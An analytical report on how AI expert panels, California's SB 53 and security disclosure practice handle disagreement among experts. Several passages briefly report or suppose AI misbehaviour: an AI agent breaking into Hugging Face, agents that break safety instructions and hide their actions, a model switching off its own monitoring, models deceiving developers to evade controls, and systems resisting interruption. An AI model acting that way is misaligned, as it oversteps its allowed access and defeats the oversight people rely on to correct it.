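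A separate team of just over 30 people writes the assessment. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the national nominees, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to companies and civil society organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept.

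The UK government's rules for the first edition, its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let Bengio appoint the writers and settle the final wording. He and the secretariat must look for consensus among the nominees, and he decides if they don't find it. A nominee who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition gives Bengio, as chair, "ultimate responsibility" but says that he and the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. It also says that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any other contributor. This arrangement is close to deliberative acceptance, except that outsiders can't see how the contributors divided.

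In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the split to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's wishes, and how people will deploy them. Stirling would recognise this as conditional advice, because an official can see which assumption leads to which conclusion.

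The wording is less helpful about how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean five people or half the field, and the only guide is a list of citations. An official who wants to know whether a view is mainstream or eccentric has to look elsewhere, though Beatty and Moore thought a panel owed its readers an accurate report of this.

### How the United Nations panel reached broad agreement

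The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members serving three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add briefs on particular topics. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel's scope excludes military uses of AI.

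More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 he recommended. The United States objected. According to the Inquirer, its representative complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel and said that Washington wouldn't cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Guterres's statement answers part of the complaint, since it identifies the reviewers. But according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the digital office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so its review was less independent than Guterres's statement suggests.

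The panel first met on 3 March and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report's content as "a broad consensus" and says that it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The disclaimer doesn't identify the points that some members declined to endorse, so a reader who doubts a sentence can't find out whether anyone on the panel doubted it too.

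The panel's treatment of economics is more informative for officials. The panel cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters estimated how much AI would add to American productivity. Most of their disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario for AI progress, which suggests that they disagreed more about how the labour market will absorb AI than about how fast AI will improve. The report also lists seven examples of areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control isn't among them, although few questions divide experts more.

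### Criticism of the panel's rules and its definition of AI

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the panel began with too few rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. They didn't say how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Oweke also doubts that the panel can resist industry influence, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

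The UN's reply is about independence. According to its FAQ, members must disclose their interests, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. These rules would reassure someone worried about interference, but they don't specify how 40 people decide what counts as a broad consensus, or what a member who loses an argument can do about it. The British rules for the Safety Report give Bengio a lot of power, but they do cover both points.

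*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI Act restored only the reference to design. The UN panel describes AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or the source of a system's objectives. Salvaggio fears that policymakers who rely on this wording will overlook the people responsible. He blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks draws attention to what machines might do and away from the companies that build them.

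Salvaggio is right about the definition, but the rest of the report discusses AI's makers at length. It attributes 91% of the notable models of 2025 to private companies and says these companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm in information and persuasion, a passage he praises. The risk is that lawmakers will copy only the definition.

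### What the two reports say about cyber risk

Neither body has many security specialists. Only one of the 40 biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* mentions cybersecurity, that of Lior Rokach, a professor at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The biographies are only a sentence or two long, so they probably understate the members' security expertise. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, has worked on detecting malicious Android apps. But even on a generous count, machine learning specialists would heavily outnumber security experts.

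The Safety Report lists its contributors' employers but not their specialisms, so the security experts among them can't be counted exactly. At least one member of the writing group, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, does security research, and the report uses his test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. None of the national nominees has "security" in their job title, although Britain's nominee, Chris Johnson, spent much of his academic career on the security of safety-critical systems. The companies that reviewed the draft included the big AI developers but not CrowdStrike or Trail of Bits, the security firms that later signed OpenAI's call for action on cyber defence.

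Security experts should nevertheless appreciate the care taken in the chapter on cyber-attacks. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but they don't conclude that AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe, because better detection could also explain the rise in reported attacks. A table gives a separate verdict for each kind of attack. For instance, AI has very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but its contribution to data and password theft looks limited. Bengio and colleagues also record a disagreement about tampering. Some researchers worry that a small group could secretly train a model to serve hidden objectives, while others expect ordinary security measures to prevent this.

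The chapter gives examples of AI systems' uneven ability. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but then solved no problems in a professional one. The chapter concludes that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack by itself outside the laboratory. It relies on evidence published before December 2025, and by the following July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

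The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had newer evidence, and its account is more alarming. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after they began using advanced AI models to look for bugs, they fixed 423. One model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The panel stresses that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. It also writes that failures of alignment and weaknesses in security "interact and compound", so it treats them as one problem, although safety researchers and security experts often study them separately.

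The panel's evidence has weaknesses. It cites an announcement by Anthropic, the developer, for the programme that used new models to find flaws in widely used software, even though it complains elsewhere that developers design most of the tests of their own systems. The ban on military topics is also awkward in cybersecurity, because many of the most capable attackers work for governments. Johnson reported in September that some security experts think established controls can manage AI-driven attacks. To test that claim, officials need to know how well such controls work in ordinary organisations, and a panel with so few security specialists isn't well placed to tell them.

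### Speed without government approval

Each IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. Governments help to define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate science has become more political. But a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily disown it later.

Both AI bodies gave up government approval, which let them work much faster. The second Safety Report appeared 13 months after the first. The UN panel produced a preliminary report four months after its first meeting and plans a full one in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. Its briefs are faster still, though Oweke says they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, about two months after the incident, as an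 "advance unedited version". Another, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

Negotiators argued over this independence. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a bigger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. This was meant to win political support without giving any single government a veto, but the founding resolution contains no similar arrangement.

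The drawback is that governments have no stake in the text. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its government opposed how the panel was created. American officials can ignore findings they never approved. But an IPCC-style procedure may well have worked no better, because a government that hostile could have used line-by-line approval to block the report. Governments can also decide, through the General Assembly's 2027 review, whether the panel continues at all.

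The September brief is a test of the idea of a shared assessment, because it covers a case from which safety and security experts draw different lessons. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes both lessons. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry is that training may be producing agents that form their own goals, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief separates what happened at Hugging Face from what more capable agents might do. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Oppenheimer had asked the IPCC to treat the ice sheets in much the same way.

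The panel found it harder to stay out of policy. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then ran the story under a headline that sounds a lot like a recommendation, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The July report had already named "the most urgent governance shift required", from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Pielke would probably say the panel should either lay out several options or admit that it is advocating one.

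### How loudly to warn

At an event in New York on the day the brief came out, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked panel members about recent warnings from people who had worked in the industry. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said that people had talked about AI risk for too long as if either killer robots were coming or nothing much mattered, when the truth was "far more nuanced".

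Barral's employer builds the systems in question, so officials may discount her view, much as Senator Cruz discounted the warnings of AI companies. Ressa had sounded different in July, when the United Nations (2026) press release for the preliminary report quoted her as saying that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The two statements are compatible, since a risk can be both serious and uncertain, but newspapers would give them very different headlines.

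Bengio, who has warned about extinction himself, gave a more practical reason for restraint. He said the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted scientists to separate what they know about AI's risks from what they can only extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. He asked for a "global rational discussion" of the risks' uncertainty as well as their severity.

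## The case for agreeing on measures but not on reasons

An official who receives an assessment that records disagreement still has to decide what to do. Some people think experts can also help with that decision, provided they don't try to agree on why a measure is worth taking. A privacy campaigner and a researcher who fears human extinction might both want AI companies to publish their safety tests, and neither has to persuade the other of anything else.

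### From constitutional law to AI policy

Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome, and on a fairly modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they can't agree on something abstract, they move to something more specific. Two judges might agree that the police needed a warrant to search a particular house, even though one cares mostly about liberty and the other about keeping officers honest.

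Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, pointed out that people who write constitutions agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" and leave others to work out the particulars. This kind of agreement is common in AI policy, since nobody opposes responsible AI. The proposals for joint advice instead rely on people agreeing on particulars without having to settle the abstractions.

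Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2021. They were worried about the division between people who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, and people who study what much more capable systems might do. They feared that officials who watched these experts quarrel would start treating them as interest groups competing for attention. They also thought time was short, because people settle on a way of describing a new technology and then find it hard to change, and because groups with less public-spirited aims might organise first. Most of this argument also applies to divisions between safety researchers, security experts and technologists.

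They supported this with three historical cases. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued publicly about what nanotechnology could do, and the coverage caricatured their field as two opposing camps. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set common standards for recombinant DNA experiments. In the third case, described by Adler, a community of American arms control experts kept to the concrete goal of stopping the development of anti-missile systems and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them.

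These cases are suggestive at best. Stix and Maas say only that division may have cost the nanotechnologists influence, and nobody can know what a united field would have achieved. The biologists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than agreeing on rules for other people's companies. The arms control case is the closest match, because physicists and social scientists worked together on one specific policy.

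Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement only if the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical decision can't wait. They admit that somebody might contest both judgements. They also warn that nobody can predict which new development will divide the parties, because the parties never examined their differences. Settling on one policy may also end a conversation that would eventually have convinced both sides of a better one. They consider vague agreement the worst outcome, because it hides the dispute and gives officials nothing to carry out. They therefore want experts to agree on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests, rather than on a principle that developers should behave responsibly.

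### How three experts could support one reporting duty

Suppose a government is considering a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a public agency. A safety researcher would probably support it because the failures she worries about are rare and mostly happen inside companies. If a model switched off its own monitoring during an ordinary task, she would learn more from one good report than from another year of argument about whether models could do such a thing. She would want the incident reported even if nobody got hurt, because it may be the only warning before a larger failure.

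A security specialist could support the law for a different reason, even if he regards loss of control as science fiction. An input that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so a report from the first company attacked can protect the rest. Such reporting is also familiar to him, because California already makes companies disclose data breaches and an American cybersecurity agency collects reports of attacks.

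The engineer wants to learn from other people's mistakes, as airlines do. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the American regulator, so that pilots can admit to a near miss. She also likes that reporting would cost less than regular audits, because a company has to write a report only when something goes wrong. If her own company already keeps careful records, a legal duty to report would make sloppier competitors keep them too.

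*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the material for these arguments and also explains why such reporting systems fall short. Doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. Reporting rules that cover too much can make the important cases hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it as the reports come in.

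The three experts could still fall out over what belongs on the list. California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, shows how drafters tried to settle this. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury
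- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law offers something to each group of experts, but security specialists have reason to complain. The theft of a model's weights isn't a reportable incident until somebody is hurt, when a warning is much less useful. An AI agent that breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, also seems to fall outside the definition unless the damage is catastrophic or the agent dangerously deceived its own developer. The law serves safety researchers better, since it covers deception that has harmed nobody. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.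 The groups would have to agree separately on what the agency should do with the reports.

### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt, after state senator Scott Wiener tried in 2024 to regulate the most expensive AI models directly with a bill called SB 1047. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a model, install a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and set up a board to oversee compliance.

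Experts publicly disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, opposed it and warned that it would hurt open-source developers and university research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that any rules had to be based on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology.

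Newsom then asked Li to lead a working group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The security researcher Dawn Song was a senior adviser. Bengio reviewed the draft, and so did Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is much more sceptical about AI catastrophe. People from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute had worked on the same text, though reviewing a draft isn't the same as endorsing it.

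Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers. The final report, published in June 2025, doesn't support any particular bill. It notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is and offers principles that don't depend on the answer, which closely matches what Sunstein described. It recommends that companies publish more about where they get their data, how they manage risks, how they secure their models and how they test them before release. It also recommends legal protection for independent researchers who look for dangerous flaws and for employees who warn of dangers. Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.

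The report also gives a reason why people with different priorities could accept these measures. Critics of transparency say it harms other things people value, such as security, trade secrets or innovation. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the AI industry isn't yet at the "Pareto frontier", where getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and their competitors already know some of it. An index of leading developers gave them average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world. With scores that low, companies could probably disclose much more without giving anything up. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured where the frontier lies.

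MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, within weeks of the report. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that the final version adopted key elements of the report. The table compares the three texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in September 2025) |
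|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | A protocol before training | Public information about safety practices | A public plan that large developers must follow |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Legal protection for independent testers | A public account of how large developers use outside assessors |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; a shutdown mechanism | No recommendation | No ban and no shutdown mechanism |
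| Incidents | Reports within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Which models | Training cost above $100 million | Computing power only as a first filter | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

The law departed from the report in places. It does not legally protect independent testers. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against sorting developers by ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build a powerful model. Legislators used revenue anyway, but acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need further legislation.

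Agreement among the working group's experts may have done less to turn a public quarrel into a law than any of four other factors. The bill had become much weaker, and Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The evidence had also grown. Between the veto and the final report, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary. By then the leading developers had also promised to publish safety plans, so the law required little new of them. And Newsom could hardly dismiss recommendations from a group he had appointed.

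The list of SB 53's supporters shows that people with unrelated motives can back the same measure. It includes Redwood Research, which works on controlling misbehaving AI, as well as iron workers, Oakland Privacy, a service workers' union and a group called AI for Animals. But the three expert groups did not all support the bill. Safety organisations did, but the list contains no obvious cybersecurity organisation. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations, and many technologists' employers belonged to these groups.

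### What the Singapore Consensus includes and leaves out

Scientists have found it easier to agree on research. Singapore hosted meetings in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and each resulted in an edition of the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei took part, along with staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes that test AI. No listed contributor gives the US government as an employer. The steering committee included Bengio, Song, several Chinese scientists and the head of an industry body for the biggest developers.

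The organisers looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that helps every company and country with little or no harm to their competitive positions. They accepted that sensitive intellectual property might fall outside these areas. The 2025 edition had sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. After a year in which misuse and malfunctions increased, the contributors added preparing society for failures that nobody prevents. They also singled out problems that had become more urgent, such as openly released models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

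A companion report on AI agents comes closer to joint advice from all three groups. It sets out ten principles, beginning with "least privilege", an old rule in computer security that a program should have no more access than its task requires. Another is "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is working, which safety researchers have studied for years because they worry that a capable system might resist being stopped. Engineers who build agents would want both because customers won't buy agents they can't trust. The contributors themselves describe doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to adoption.

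The main report explicitly makes no policy recommendations. The contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, but they don't say which incentives. Their summary for policymakers lists research priorities under headings ranging from cyber-attacks to child safety. It doesn't rank the headings, so a research minister with a fixed budget would learn what scientists consider worth funding but not what to cut.

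### Sharing problems instead of worldviews

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first published in March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask for even less agreement. They want researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, discrimination and similar harms, to look for problems that both fields are already working on. They don't ask the two communities to reconcile their philosophies or to merge, and they doubt that merging is feasible or even desirable. Because the paper is about these two fields, its results offer little direct evidence about security experts.

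The two researchers collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate each one from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They counted a paper as "critical bridging" if it scored at least 3 on both. Only 59 papers did, while 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. The researchers checked 272 of the ratings themselves. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the check wasn't fully independent. Still, the results are so lopsided that a fair number of rating mistakes wouldn't change the overall picture.

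They found that both fields doubt whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to, and they consider a joint account of what such tests can prove the biggest opportunity. Such an account would help officials judge whether a company's test results mean anything, whichever risks worry them. They also want joint studies of how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, methods that make a model less likely to produce toxic language can also bias it against marginalised groups, so a fix for one field's problem may create a problem for the other.

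The result most relevant to security is discouraging, because none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust, including against attackers, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The researchers who talk to the other field mostly talk about values and governance. Both fields study what happens when companies release a model's weights to the public, but safety researchers tend to focus on misuse, while ethics researchers care more about who controls the technology and who can afford it. They could work together for years and still give a minister opposite advice about banning such releases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out cases in which one side can gain only if the other loses.

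### When a measure has costs

Critics can argue that agreements of this kind fail as soon as a measure has to compete with others, which is when officials most need advice. Suppose an agency can fund only one of three things: tests for deceptive behaviour, better protection of model weights against theft, or computing time for outside researchers. The safety researcher ranks them in that order. The security specialist puts protection first, then computing time, then tests. The engineer puts computing time first, then tests, then protection. Two of the three prefer tests to protection, two prefer protection to computing time, and two prefer computing time to tests, so no option beats both of the others in a majority vote, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. All three experts agree that every item is worth having, but the agency still doesn't know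 which to fund. To help it choose, they would have to discuss how likely and how bad each harm is, which they didn't have to do to reach their agreement.

California's experience mostly supports the critics. SB 1047 already contained a duty to report incidents, which few people objected to. Experts fought over the expensive parts, and SB 53 passed without them. SB 53's supporters argued that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing it. The working group's argument about the Pareto frontier has the same limit, because it applies only while companies can still disclose more without giving up much.

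Defenders can answer that modest measures make the harder choices easier later. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes SB 53 as a start that builds up evidence for future regulation. If reports showed that thieves were going after model weights every month and that models hardly ever deceived their developers, the safety researcher might change her ranking. This approach works well for common harms but badly for a catastrophe that might happen once, because a few quiet years would prove very little. SB 53's narrow definition also means that the state may never hear about many of the thefts.

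Legislators can also set a date for reopening the agreement, which partly addresses Stix and Maas's worry that such agreements are brittle. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These reviews would let experts argue again about which companies the law should cover, but they wouldn't reopen the question of whether publishing plans and reporting incidents is enough, which Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raised within days of the law taking effect.

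Settling for a modest measure is riskier for some experts than for others. An engineer who thinks catastrophe is unlikely gives up almost nothing by supporting a reporting law. But if legislators then consider the matter closed, a safety researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely may have used up her best chance of getting the audits and release rules she wanted.

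## The case for shared reporting and testing procedures

Many security practitioners start from shared procedures because, in their experience, specialists who follow the same steps give consistent answers, largely regardless of what they believe about the future. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who thinks the idea absurd can report a flaw on the same form, rate it on the same scale and warn the same people in the same order. Security experts have handled flaws in ordinary software this way for decades, and several groups are now trying to build an equivalent for AI.

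### How security experts handle software flaws

The central practice is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it and writes a patch. Everyone involved observes an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until an agreed date. If many companies need to act, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988, can help. Users get a patch before most attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report.

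Experts also need to know when they are talking about the same flaw. Since 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has run a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw one number. Before that, two security products could list one flaw under different names, and a customer couldn't tell whether the products had found one problem or two. The catalogue relies on US government money, and MITRE's contract to run it nearly lapsed in April 2025.

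A severity scale, an agreed way to rate how serious a flaw is, helps people decide what to fix first. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer stands for a number. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)], where *C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability
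- Exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*, where the four numbers depend on where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server, without a password or a user's help, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, so it scores 9.8 and counts as "critical". If the assessor decides that success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, *K* falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score drops to 8.1, which counts as "high". Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a table built from experts' comparisons, but assessors still have to answer the questions.

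People who rate flaws with CVSS can disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2024) had CVSS users rate flaws and later asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again. About two-thirds changed the severity rating of at least some flaws. A common procedure is still useful because it narrows disagreement to a few specific questions, though people can answer those questions differently.

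Companies also exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which serve particular industries. A US presidential directive encouraged them in 1998, and banks opened theirs the next year. A bank under attack can describe what it sees to its competitors, often anonymously, so that they can block the same attack. Members do not have to agree on policy to do this.

### One flaw, from first signs to public notice

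The biggest recent test of these procedures involved PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history of one flaw, CVE-2026-109618. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave partly prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server without logging in.

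A developer found the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing a different one that outside auditors had reported. The security team could imagine an attack but had no working example, and other problems had a clearer impact. It drafted several fixes, but one might break existing websites, another might make servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure" of the team's decision process and its resources. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

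One example comes from August 2026, during OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gave open-source projects access to AI models for cybersecurity that OpenAI otherwise restricted. The security firm Calif audited PHP as part of the programme and, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, found a flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Wiz, another security firm, reported further ways to attack the flaw on 24 August.

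Most people don't get PHP directly from the project, so repairing the code was only part of the job. Volker Dusch, an engineer who worked on the response, described the rest in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The fix had to pass through the makers of operating systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and through the ready-made software packages built on top of them. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the PHP team didn't know. Cloudflare and similar firms prepared filters to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Nearly 100 vendors took part and planned to tell the public on 22 October.

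On this point the procedure worked as its supporters promise. The developers, the security firms and the AI company had different interests, and some of them soon fell out badly. But they all told the public to update immediately, and so did America's cybersecurity agency.

### How the embargo broke

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the catalogue numbers of PHP's two critical flaws began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the person responsible hadn't known about any restrictions. PHP announced that fixes were coming and brought their release forward by a day, while some distributors were still preparing their versions. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of the attack.

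One of the participants, Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, had received the patch in confidence. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, it published software that contained the fix. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there were no confirmed exploits and that people had only been "probing, trying to exploit". Barnes sides with PHP and points out that such probing is constant.

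Two other accounts help explain the disagreement. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October. The security firm OffSeq recorded traffic to decoy servers in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), and the earliest suspicious request came about 16 hours before the patch. But the decoys couldn't be broken into, so OffSeq's record doesn't show whether any of the attempts would have worked. Lorenc and Adermann may well have been looking at similar evidence. The rule allowed early release if attackers were exploiting the flaw, and nobody had settled whether a failed attempt counted as exploitation.

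They would have had less trouble with the severity scale. According to OffSeq, PHP rated the flaws 9.2 and the security firm watchTowr rated them 10.0. Both scores count as "critical", so a system administrator would have responded the same way to either.

The damage was smaller than many feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nine days after the patch, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because there would be little damage whether the defence had succeeded or the threat had been exaggerated. Some of the panic was unfounded, since Dusch found that the supposed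 attacks shown in several screenshots worked only against specially modified software.

### What Katie Moussouris concluded

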